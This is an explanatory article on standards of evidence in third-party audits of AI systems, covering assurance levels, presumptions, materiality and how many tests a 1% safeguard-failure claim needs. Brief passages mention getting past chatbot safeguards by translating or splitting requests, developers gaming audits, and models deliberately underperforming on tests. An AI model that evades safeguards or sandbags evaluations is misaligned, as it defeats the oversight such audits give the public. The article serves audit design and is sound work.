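# Third-Party Audits of AI Systems and the Standard of Evidence for Compliance Findings

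## Audits, findings and standards of evidence

An audit examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria and ends in a finding. In the most familiar kind, outside accountants examine a company's books and give an opinion on them. Regulators do something similar with products. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration checks cars against federal safety rules, and the Environmental Protection Agency audits the fuel economy that manufacturers declare. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use the car industry as an analogy for what auditors could do with artificial intelligence.

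Audits of AI systems are relatively new. New York City has required a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools since 2023, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. More recently, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Outside experts with access to non-public information would verify the companies' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against the relevant standards.

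How much readers should rely on a compliance finding depends on the work the auditor did. An auditor could write the same sentence, "the system complies", after an afternoon with a chatbot or a year inside the company. A standard of evidence specifies how strong the evidence must be before the auditor may write that sentence.

### From a claim to a release decision

Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot. In its safety policy, the developer defines a class of harmful requests, such as requests for working malicious software, and claims that at most 1% of them get past the chatbot's safeguards.

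The claim is the criterion, the general term for the rule, policy or claim against which an auditor judges a system. Evidence is anything that helps show whether the chatbot meets the criterion, such as the developer's own test results, the logs behind them, new tests by the auditor, and interviews with the people who decided what counts as a harmful answer. The auditor uses the evidence to reach a compliance finding, a statement that the chatbot satisfies the criterion or fails it. The report gives the finding, its scope and its limits to readers who were not present at the audit. Someone, usually the developer's management, then decides whether to release the chatbot.

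The auditor's role ends with the report. Confirming a developer's claim that at most 1% of the requests its system should block get through does not make that rate acceptable. If a million such requests arrive in a year, ten thousand can get through without making the claim false. Brundage and colleagues raise a related concern about empty claims. If a company claims only that it thought about safety before deployment, confirming this is worth very little.

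An audit can go wrong before any testing if the claim being audited is unclear. The claim may not specify whether a user who rephrases a request twenty times and succeeds on the last try has made one request or twenty, whether half an answer counts, or whether the claim covers the version that business customers get, with some filters off. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), a paper on auditing whether AI systems hold up under difficult conditions, recommends that auditors start from a clearly defined claim rather than whichever test is available, and that they keep every finding traceable to the evidence and the test conditions.

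*AspisAI* (2026), a framework for automated compliance checks, gives a small example of a traceable finding. One of its rules requires an approved access policy, multi-factor login switched on, and multi-factor login covering at least 90% of systems. In the worked case, the evidence confirms the first two conditions but shows only 85% coverage, because one database is still waiting for an upgrade. The output identifies the shortfall and the relevant clause, so the company doesn't have to guess why it was found non-compliant. Login settings are easy to audit, though, because a computer can read the coverage directly. No log records the share of harmful requests that would get past a chatbot, so the auditor has to choose a sample and estimate the share from it.

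### Audits, evaluations and auditors

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. If researchers send a chatbot 500 harmful requests and 3 get through, the result is 0.6%. That number becomes audit evidence when someone compares it with a claimed limit of 1% in order to state a finding. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring companies as well as models, "verification" for confirming a specific claim, and "assessment" for any mixture of the two, with audits as one systematic kind of assessment. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) puts the most weight on the outcome. An audit must end in something like a pass or a fail that others can act on, whereas a risk assessment may end in an open list of concerns.

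Published work often ignores these distinctions. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed research on auditing AI as part of larger systems, checking for independent auditors and systematic adherence to a standard or certification. Most of the audits had no outside auditor and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard, so on the whole they resembled evaluations. However, over 66% were concepts or proposals, so these figures describe a young research field better than they describe the work of commercial auditors.

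Researchers define "third-party" auditors differently. Cen and Alur classify auditors by their tie to the company. Internal auditors work there, external auditors are independent but hired by the company, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profit groups, are not hired by the company. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" for independent outsiders generally and treat payment by the company as a conflict of interest that needs managing. A testing firm under contract to a chatbot's developer is therefore an external auditor for Cen and Alur but a third-party auditor for Brundage and colleagues. Lam and colleagues count even an outside contractor's work as internal when there are no strict rules against conflicts of interest.

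A third-party auditor is any auditor outside the company, whether or not the company pays. This wider sense suits AI developers better because outsiders who see their non-public information typically do so under a contract. Payment still affects how much a finding should be trusted. An unpaid outsider loses no client by reporting bad news, but usually sees much less than a paid one.

### The steps of a criterion audit

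Lam and colleagues modelled their procedure, the criterion audit, on financial auditing and have used it on hiring tools under the New York law. A criterion audit is an independent outside evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a normative framework, such as a law. The criteria must be conditions that the auditor can observe or verify, and must allow an unambiguous opinion based on the evidence the auditor can get. Lam and colleagues list the qualities of a suitable criterion as relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. They take these from *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 Revised*, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance on anything other than past accounts. A 1% claim with no settled meaning of "request" fails on understandability, and probably on reliability too.

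The auditor first scopes the audit, using a questionnaire or interviews to learn what the system consists of. For the chatbot, this means the model version, the filters on inputs and outputs, and any special settings for particular customers. The developer then submits the list of test requests, the grading rules, the results and the policy documents as evidence. The auditor reads this evidence, may ask for more or talk to staff, and forms a preliminary opinion.

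Next the auditor checks that the evidence is true. Lam and colleagues suggest looking at official communication logs, or watching staff redo a calculation during an interview. The opinion becomes final only after this check. The published report must state at least the result on each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. It would normally also include the scope, a statement on independence and a summary of the work. The developer may read the draft, but only to correct factual errors and omissions that could have materially affected it. A certificate recording the outcome can follow.

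In this sequence the developer does the testing and the auditor examines the tests, which Lam and colleagues call indirect verification. They prefer it to direct assessment, where the auditor runs the tests, partly because it scales and partly because auditors have little critical distance from tests they made themselves. They concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping, and for the 1% claim that concession looks decisive. An auditor who watches an engineer recompute 0.6% from 500 stored results can confirm the arithmetic but would not learn whether the engineers had picked easy requests, so the auditor has good reason to send at least some new ones. Critical distance can easily be kept by having one team run the tests and another review them, and Lam and colleagues allow a mixture of the two approaches.

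### What a standard of evidence settles

Suppose the auditor sends ten harmful requests and the safeguards stop all ten. Whether this proves the developer's claim depends on the presumption, which is what the auditor takes to be true until the evidence overturns it. If the auditor presumes compliance, ten clean results give no reason to abandon that presumption, and the developer passes. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, ten results are far too few, because a chatbot that lets 5% of such requests through would still stop all ten about 60% of the time.

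Cen and Alur connect this choice to the legal burden of proof. Under a presumption of compliance, the auditor has to prove noncompliance, so a developer benefits from handing over as little as possible. A presumption of noncompliance gives the developer a strong incentive to supply evidence, because the finding against it stands if it provides none.

A standard also sets how much error is tolerable. An auditor can wrongly find a system compliant (a false pass) or wrongly find it non-compliant (a false alarm). With a fixed amount of evidence, reducing the risk of one error raises the risk of the other. The public bears most of the harm from a false pass, while a false alarm delays a safe product and mainly hurts its maker and would-be users. The presumption and this tolerance together determine how many tests the 1% claim needs.

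A standard of evidence also has to specify how hard the auditor must look, including the methods, access and time required. An auditor testing whether a model will help write malicious software could send thousands of bluntly worded requests in plain English and obtain a very precise estimate of how often the model complies. But the calculated chance of error applies only to the kind of request in the sample, and people who want malicious software will translate the request, disguise it as homework or split it into harmless-looking parts. Accountants define their own searches by the nature, timing and extent of their procedures, and they have based their two levels of assurance largely on these.

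### Courtroom standards and levels of assurance

Courts in English-speaking countries have their own terms for strength of evidence. In most civil suits, the claimant must show that the alleged facts are more likely true than not, which lawyers often describe as a probability above 50%. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence in some civil matters with grave consequences, such as committing a person to a psychiatric hospital. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges have mostly declined to attach numbers to the two higher standards.

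Accountants start from the idea of an assurance engagement. APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), an Australian standard, defines this as work in which a practitioner seeks "sufficient appropriate evidence" for a conclusion that will raise the confidence of users other than the party responsible for the matter. There are two levels of assurance, which the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) explains for sustainability reports. Reasonable assurance leads to a positive opinion, which for the chatbot would be roughly that at most 1% of the defined requests get past the safeguards. Limited assurance takes less work and leads to a negative statement, such as "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the claim is false." Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because auditors test selectively and most of their evidence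 is persuasive rather than conclusive.

Limited assurance does not correspond to "more likely than not", nor reasonable assurance to "beyond reasonable doubt". A courtroom standard concerns how convinced the judge or jury must be once the evidence is in, but limited assurance has no such fixed point. According to the IAASB, it can lie anywhere from just above a level that is clearly more than inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance, and there is no minimum amount of further procedures as such. An auditor can therefore honestly report that nothing came to their attention without holding that the claim is probably true.

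The two scales also guard against opposite mistakes. Proof beyond reasonable doubt protects the accused from a wrongful conviction, which in an audit would be a false alarm. Accountants aim to reduce "engagement risk", the risk of giving an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong, which in practice is the risk of a false pass. Raising the standard of proof in a criminal court therefore makes it easier for the defendant to be acquitted, while raising the level of assurance makes it harder for the developer to pass. A court must also decide for one side even when the evidence is thin, whereas an auditor who cannot get enough evidence may decline to give a conclusion.

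The scales come close when a limited engagement turns up something suspicious. The IAASB then expects the auditor to keep investigating until they can conclude either that a material misstatement is not likely or that there is one. For example, if a tester finds a phrasing that works one time in three, the auditor cannot rely on the negative wording and has to find out whether that phrasing pushes the overall rate above 1%.

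Readers can easily take "nothing came to our attention" to mean "safe". Accountants call the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors actually undertake the "expectations gap". Brundage and colleagues hope that a finer scale for AI developers will help, and propose four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest corresponds to limited assurance and the second to reasonable assurance.

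### Materiality

An error or omission is material when it is large enough to change the decision of someone who relies on the audit. Auditors do not fail a company for immaterial errors. For example, a developer might report a rate of 0.6% to a customer who cares whether it is below 1%. If the auditor recalculates the rate as 0.7%, the customer will probably make the same decision, but a recalculated rate of 1.4% could change it.

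An omission can be material even when every figure is correct. Suppose the developer tested requests only in English and did not disclose this. The 0.6% figure would be accurate, but a buyer in Brazil would want to know that other languages were not tested. Under the accountants' standard ISSA 5000, the practitioner must determine a materiality level for quantitative disclosures, but for qualitative ones must consider materiality. Lam and colleagues list several forms that materiality judgements can take in an AI audit, including statistical tests and assessments of whether the company's justification for a choice is reasonable or whether the company is trying to game the process.

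The definition of materiality leaves open whose decisions count. Financial auditors consider those of investors and lenders, who read the report and have money at stake. Many people a chatbot's failures could harm are not its customers and do not read audit reports. An auditor who considers only what would change a paying customer's decision could dismiss a rare failure as immaterial even if it matters a great deal to others.

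### Evidence that is usable and evidence that carries weight

Lawyers distinguish between admissibility, which is whether a court will consider a piece of evidence at all, and probative value, which is how much the evidence proves once the court considers it. Auditors easily confuse the two. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) applies the distinction to outsiders who audit an online system by querying it, using French civil procedure as its example.

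In some jurisdictions, admissibility depends on how the auditor got the evidence. A judge may refuse the results, however sound the method, if the auditor queried a website automatically against its terms of use or fed it real people's CVs without their consent. The judge may still admit them if the breach was necessary to support the claim and proportionate to what was at stake. A regulator with legal powers, or an auditor with a contract, avoids most of these problems. In the United States, federal courts and some state courts apply the Daubert standard to scientific evidence. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, points out that one Daubert factor is whether standards control the operation of the technique. It also warns that a poorly designed standard can lend credibility to an inadequate audit, so following a standard may help get evidence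 admitted without improving its quality.

Le Merrer and colleagues contrast the evidential weight of two kinds of audit. The first checks a precise rule. If a travel site declares that it ranks flights by price, one pair of flights in the wrong order proves a breach. Anybody can repeat the search by hand, so the result should count for as much as evidence gathered manually. The second kind infers general behaviour by sending the system many queries, building a substitute model from the answers and studying the substitute. The weight of this evidence is uncertain because findings about the substitute are only assumed to hold for the real system, and no court had ruled on the matter at the time of their paper.

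The 1% claim is precise, like the flight rule, but a single harmful answer cannot refute it because the claim allows for some. A test that finds no harmful answers does not prove it either. Le Merrer and colleagues note that when auditors find no violation within a limited number of queries, they have a statistical guarantee, not a definite answer. The developer and the auditor could agree on a fixed list of requests and count the harmful answers, which would make the finding hard to dispute. But the finding would cover only that list, and auditors would still have to infer whether the list resembles what people will type into the chatbot.

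## Burden of proof and the number of tests

An auditor who estimates a failure rate from a sample can reach a wrong finding by chance. Statisticians handle this risk with hypothesis tests, and Cen and Alur describe an audit as one. In their notation, g(f) measures how far a system f exceeds what a requirement allows, so the system complies when g(f) ≤ 0. For the chatbot whose safeguards may let through at most 1% of harmful requests, g(f) is the true share that gets through, minus 1%. A chatbot with a true share of 0.6% complies, and one with 1.4% doesn't.

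Other requirements fit the same form. If a law requires a hiring tool's selection rates for men and women to be within four percentage points of each other, g(f) is the gap between the two rates minus four points. If a rule forbids any answer above a certain level of toxicity, g(f) depends on the most toxic answer, and one answer above that level is enough to show a breach. A limit on a rate is harder to audit because the auditor has to count outcomes over many tests.

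Nobody can observe g(f) directly, since it depends on requests that people have not sent yet. The auditor therefore needs a rule for turning evidence, say 100 test requests and the answers to them, into a finding. Cen and Alur build the rule from a presumption (statisticians call it the null hypothesis), a tolerance for error, and a model, meaning the auditor's assumptions about how the system produced the evidence. The calculations below start from the simplest model, which assumes that each test request is a random draw from the harmful requests people will really send, that the result of one test has no bearing on the next, and that the auditor always recognises a harmful answer.

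The chances of a false pass and of a false alarm both depend on the system's true failure rate. For example, a non-compliant chatbot that fails 1.1% of the time is far more likely to pass than one that fails 10% of the time. Statistical terms such as "false positive" and "Type I error" can refer to either mistake, depending on what the audit presumes. Cen and Alur mainly presume compliance, so their "false positive" is a false alarm. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) presume that a language model is unreliable until the evidence shows otherwise, so their "Type I error" is a false pass. A 5% error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the presumption.

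### Presuming that the system complies

Suppose the auditor can run 100 tests, presumes that the chatbot complies, and accepts a false alarm at most 5% of the time. A compliant chatbot is most likely to cause a false alarm if it fails exactly 1% of the time, the highest rate allowed. It would then fail three or more of the 100 tests about 7.9% of the time, which is above the 5% limit, and four or more about 1.8% of the time. So the auditor needs at least four failures to object.

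A chatbot that fails 2% of the time, twice the rate the developer claims, will still pass the audit about 86% of the time by failing three tests or fewer. The audit limits how often a compliant developer is wrongly accused, but not how often a non-compliant one passes. The table shows how the outcome changes with the number of tests.

| Tests | Failures needed to object | Chance that a 2% system passes | Chance that a 5% system passes |
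|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 98% | 91% |
| 100 | 4 | 86% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 15% | almost zero |

A presumption of compliance gives developers an incentive to withhold evidence. A developer that suspects its chatbot fails 5% of the time would much rather allow ten tests than a thousand, and with no evidence at all it is certain to pass.

A test that fails to overturn a presumption doesn't confirm it. Four failures in 100 tests are good evidence against a claimed failure rate of 1%, but three failures are hardly evidence for it. A requirement that results be "statistically significant", as New York has for audits of hiring tools, is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies what the auditor should presume.

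### Presuming that the system does not comply

An auditor who presumes non-compliance starts by assuming that the chatbot fails at least 1% of the time, and looks for results that would be surprising if this were true. A hundred clean tests would not be very surprising, because a chatbot that fails 1% of the time would produce them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A chatbot would produce them only 5% of the time if its failure rate were 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 2.95%. The auditor can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, by which n clean tests support an upper limit of roughly 3/n.

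Showing that the rate is below 1% takes enough clean tests that 0.99ⁿ falls to 5% or less. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.99) ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 tests. *RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on improving automated graders, uses this formula to mark a claim "unsupported" whenever the sample is so small that even a perfect result could not establish it. An auditor could do the same before running anything. If a developer offers 200 test results for a 1% claim, the finding can't be a pass under this presumption, whatever the results are.

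One failure does not have to sink the developer, provided that the auditor has allowed for it in advance. The auditor then needs the chance of zero or one failures, for a chatbot that fails 1% of the time, to be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

The smallest n that satisfies this is 473. Allowing two failures takes 628 tests.

A stricter limit adds far more tests than a lower false pass rate does. At the 1% limit, an auditor needs 230 clean tests to keep the false pass rate to 10%, and 459 to keep it to 1%. The choice of rate should depend on the consequences of each kind of mistake, but within this range it only doubles the number of tests. At a 5% false pass rate, lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of clean tests needed tenfold, from 299 to 2,995. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same two figures and compares them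 with the sizes of eight public sets of test prompts. Seven of the eight have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has 2,100, so none could support a 0.1% limit.

Showing that failures are very rare can take an impractical number of tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a computer program fails at most once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a failure. It proposes proving mathematically that most of the program's inputs are safe and testing only the rest. This method is mostly unavailable to AI auditors, because nobody can yet prove much about how a chatbot will answer free text. Kaur concludes that for sufficiently rare harms, people should stop asking for larger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence. That seems right, although it leaves open how strong the other evidence would have to be.

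### The price of strictness

The presumption of non-compliance protects the public from false passes, but it also causes some good systems to fail. Suppose a chatbot fails only 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the rate its developer claims. An audit that requires 299 tests without a failure would still find it non-compliant about 26% of the time.

| Failures allowed | Tests | Chance that a 0.1% system passes | Chance that a 0.5% system passes |
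|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

All three plans hold the false pass rate at 5% for a chatbot that fails exactly 1% of the time. They differ in how often they pass compliant systems, but all of them often reject a chatbot that fails 0.5% of the time, well under the 1% limit. For that chatbot to pass about 80% of the time, the auditor would need to run roughly 2,000 tests. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying automated control systems, describes the same effect, in which the number of tests needed grows rapidly as the true rate approaches the limit.

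A presumption of non-compliance gives the developer a reason to pay for more tests, as intended, but no reason to be honest about which tests it ran. A developer could run 400 tests, see three failures, and submit 299 of the clean ones. The burden of proof encourages the developer to select evidence as much as to supply it, so the auditor needs either the complete logs or fresh tests.

A 5% false pass rate is the chance that a chatbot at the limit passes. The chance that a chatbot that passed is at the limit also depends on what the auditor knew beforehand, so a system that passed is not necessarily 95% likely to comply. Suppose the auditor thinks it equally likely that the true failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. After 299 clean tests, the 1% rate still has a probability of about 18%, because a chatbot that fails 0.5% of the time doesn't pass all 299 tests very often either. Kaur calculates that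 458 clean tests are needed to shift the odds between these two rates by a factor of ten.

When audit results are inconclusive, the finding depends on whether the auditor presumes compliance. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores language models on Australian clinical policy, has a pass mark of 95%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an uncertainty interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. Because the interval includes the pass mark, the benchmark's rule classes the result as "undecided". An auditor who presumed compliance would have passed the model, while one who presumed non-compliance would have failed it. If the model kept scoring 92.7%, reaching a verdict would take about 350 questions.

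### What the sums assume

People who write test prompts usually start from a few dozen templates and vary the wording. If a chatbot refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next, so the tests are not independent and provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated requests would. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The auditor's 299 clean tests count as about 157 independent ones and support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.9% instead of 1%. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation, but any positive correlation makes a system with a given failure rate more likely to pass every test by chance.

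A related problem is whether to count prompts or responses. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an earlier model by Anthropic. Out of 328 held-out prompts, four produced a response that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Counting each prompt as one test gives an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, which would leave a 1% claim undecided. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't work out the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

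The calculations also assume that the auditor recognises every harmful answer. Auditors often have a second language model grade the answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Feng and colleagues show how the grader's mistakes change the limit. Suppose the grader flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. It will flag 5% of answers from a perfect chatbot and 5.85% from a chatbot that fails 1% of the time. Even the perfect chatbot has almost no chance of 299 clean results, so the auditor has to distinguish a 5% flag rate from a 5.85% one.

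To do this, the auditor must know the grader's own error rate precisely. If people have labelled 100 harmless answers to check the grader against, the estimate of the 5% error rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, far more than the difference of 0.85 points. Feng and colleagues' method builds this uncertainty into the pass mark, which keeps false passes under control but makes it harder for good systems to pass than if the auditor knew the grader's error rates exactly. Their main example uses a limit of 25%, where a 5% error rate matters much less. A 5% error rate is plausible. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses 5% as the typical share of verdicts that change when a Claude or Gemini model grades the same item again.

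The most important assumption is that the test requests resemble real use. Kaur points out that finding no failures on one mixture of requests puts no limit on the failure rate for a different mixture, unless the auditor has some reason to connect the two. For example, the chatbot may fail on requests that are rare in the test but common in use.

### When someone is searching for failures

An adversary who wants malicious software adjusts each request after a refusal instead of sending requests at random. Even without skill, a person whose attempts each have an independent 1% chance of success will succeed about 18% of the time with 20 tries and about 95% of the time with 299. The auditor uses the same formula in reverse, to infer a failure rate from test results. A skilled person does much better, and once they find a phrasing that works one time in three, they can publish it. The share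 of harmful requests that get through then rises well above what the auditor measured, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

The auditor can respond by searching for failures too, but the simple calculations then no longer apply. An auditor who follows up every promising lead will find failures more often than ordinary users do, so the share of their attempts that succeed doesn't estimate any rate in real use. The auditor also can't count each failed attempt as a separate test that the system passed. Kaur counts a hundred requests from an expert who adapts each to the last answer as one trial. A second trial requires a different person who starts again without any information from the first.

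One failed campaign to break a chatbot can still be strong evidence that it lacks a serious weakness. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of chatbots with the weakness and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the chatbot has the weakness fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that an auditor using a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to get as much evidence when distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If the campaign breaks 85% of acceptable chatbots, however, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than that single one, because luck or clumsiness would explain the failures nearly as well as the absence of the weakness would. These percentages are illustrative. Finding the real ones requires running the campaign against a model known to have the weakness, and Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report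 how often the campaign succeeds.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, test whether a system falls below a target on any sizeable group of inputs, rather than on average. An auditor searching for such a group can make two presumptions. The first is that no such group exists, which the auditor rejects once enough failures accumulate. The second is that the auditor's own search will eventually find one, which the auditor rejects if the search repeatedly fails to do so. Rejecting the second presumption means that the system has passed this particular search, but doesn't show that it has no weak groups.

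An auditor may show quite early that a system fails, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can usefully pass a system before the auditor has used up the search budget. In one simulation, they planted a weakness in a model's answers to chemistry questions. An auditor who knew where to look needed only about 15 to 25 observations to show that the model failed, while auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed it.

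They also audited a language-model tool that extracts facts such as a patient's housing situation from clinical notes. The tool agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, above the target of 83%, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and found the tool non-compliant, which a test of the average would have missed. However, the method only covered groups that made up at least 5% of inputs, and a single phrasing that defeats a chatbot's safeguards makes up far less.

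An auditor who finds a behavior by searching for it can still estimate how often it occurs by collecting new data. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) does this with paraphrases of a question. After the search, the auditor sets the number of further tests, draws new paraphrases independently of those used in the search, and calculates a bound on the rate from the new ones alone. The bound applies only to paraphrases from the source the auditor sampled.

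### Repeated tests and many criteria

The 5% false pass rate applies to a single round of testing, planned in advance, on one version of a system. Suppose a developer submits ten versions of a chatbot one after another, each failing exactly 1% of the time, and the auditor runs 299 fresh tests on each. The chance that at least one version passes is about 40%. The developer may not intend to deceive anyone, since companies revise products after failed audits. But an auditor who sees only the last version and its failure-free results would not know how weak the evidence is.

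The same thing happens when an auditor keeps extending a test. Suppose the auditor plans 299 tests, sees one failure, and continues to 473, the number that allows one failure. Each rule alone has a false pass rate of 5%, but using both gives about 7.6%. If the auditor also continues to 628 after a second failure, the rate rises to about 9.3%. *AusClinBench* acknowledges a similar weakness. Its rule sets no maximum number of questions in advance, so checking the verdict as questions are added would inflate the error rate. Its pass mark also rose from 90% to 95% after some results were known, which made it easier to find that models fail.

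Most audits check many criteria, and the presumption determines which type of error becomes more likely with more criteria. For example, an audit might cover 20 categories of harmful request, each with its own limit. If the auditor presumes compliance and tolerates a 5% false alarm rate in each category, a system exactly at every limit could have as much as a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerance by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% per category here. This makes violations harder to detect, so a developer with a real problem in one category is less likely to be caught if the audit covers many.

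If the auditor presumes non-compliance and requires a pass in all 20 categories, the auditor needs no correction to limit false passes, because a system with one bad category still has to pass the test for that category. But good systems become more likely to fail. A chatbot that fails 0.1% of the time in every category would pass all 20 of the 299-test rules only about once in 400 audits. To pass such a system reliably, the auditor would have to allow some failures and run many more tests. Cen and Alur list multiple testing as a limitation of their account. They add that using the same data in several audits invalidates the guarantees and that nobody may know in advance how many audits there will be.

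### Tests that allow the auditor to look

Sequential tests let the auditor check the results as they arrive and stop at any point without inflating the error rate. Abraham Wald developed an early version in the 1940s. A recent approach treats the test as a series of bets. An auditor who presumes that the chatbot fails at least 1% of the time could use it as follows.

The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the chatbot's answers will be clean. Each clean answer multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, a gain of about 0.9%, because a clean answer is that much more likely from a chatbot that fails 0.1% of the time than from one that fails 1% of the time. Each failure cuts the money to a tenth, because a failure is a tenth as likely from the first chatbot as from the second. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the bets don't make money on average, and by Ville's inequality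 the chance of the money ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore pass the chatbot as soon as the money reaches 20 units, however often they have checked the results.

A plan that lets testing continue after a failure requires 332 tests if there are no failures, compared with 299 under the fixed plan, and 587 instead of 473 if there is one. A chatbot that fails 0.1% of the time can still pass after one early failure, whereas it would not pass under the 299-test rule.

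*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) applies betting to the opposite presumption, that the model is fair. An imaginary sceptic bets that the model treats two groups differently, and the auditor finds it unfair if the sceptic's wealth passes a set threshold. The paper compares this method with ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Testing each new batch of data without any correction produced false alarm rates far above the intended level. Halving the allowed false alarm rate with each batch mostly fixed this but made the tests slow. Betting almost always found the unfair models sooner at a given false alarm rate, though detecting a gap half as large still takes about four times as much data. Because the method presumes fairness, a sceptic who never reaches the threshold hasn't shown that the model is fair.

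Betting also works across many groups at once. The usual correction for testing 20 groups requires the sceptic's money in at least one group to reach 400 instead of 20. This is reasonable if only one group has a problem, but when many do, it wastes evidence by using only the largest sum. In that case, multiplying the money from all the groups together raises the alarm much sooner. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) combines both approaches so that the auditor doesn't have to guess how many groups have problems.

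*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses sequential tests to detect whether a developer has changed a language model since a regulator approved it, when the regulator can only send the model queries. The regulator sends the same prompts to the approved version and the current one, scores the answers for something like toxicity, and bets that the scores differ. A tolerance setting allows for small, harmless changes. In experiments with three open models, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training to varying degrees and tested each altered version against the original. The test detected the least altered versions of one model, Llama 3, almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and larger changes took only hundreds of prompts to detect. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

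This test is much cheaper than repeating the whole audit after every update, but the regulator has to keep a copy of the approved version to compare against. Any mistake in the original finding also carries over, so if the approved version was a false pass, a result of "no change" means that the chatbot is still non-compliant.

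## Levels of assurance

Even after 299 clean tests, an auditor must still trust, for example, that the developer supplied the version customers will use and did not switch on an extra filter for the audit. More tests of the same version would not reveal a swapped version or an added filter. Brundage and colleagues grade audits of AI developers largely by how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), the auditor relies heavily on the company's own statements. At AAL-4, the finding should hold even if the company is trying to cheat.

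The level describes confidence in the finding, so an auditor could report at a high level that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
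| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

### The two levels within reach

An AAL-1 audit covers one system. The auditor can query several versions of it and switch its input and output filters on and off. The auditor also sees the reasoning text the model writes before answering and the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, which goes slightly beyond black-box access. The company supplies an organisation chart, an overview of its safeguards and signed statements about matters such as training. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, makes a limited attempt to break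 the safeguards, and interviews a few key staff about who reports to whom.

An AAL-1 assessment is enough to find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor would probably miss capabilities that take skill to elicit, and would not learn whether staff do what the documents describe. In a sample conclusion from Brundage and colleagues, a three-week evaluation "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at this level. They concede that AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit by the standards of some other fields.

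At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence they gather first-hand. The company provides grey-box access to its key systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of its computing use, and unredacted safety cases. The auditor can remove all safeguards to see how the model behaves without them. They rerun a sample of the company's evaluations, look for signs that the model deliberately underperforms on tests, and use statistical signatures of its behaviour to check that the model under audit is the one customers get. They also read release checklists and interview safety, security, policy and product staff to compare the written procedure with what people did. At this level, the auditor might conclude that they reproduced the company's capability evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure.

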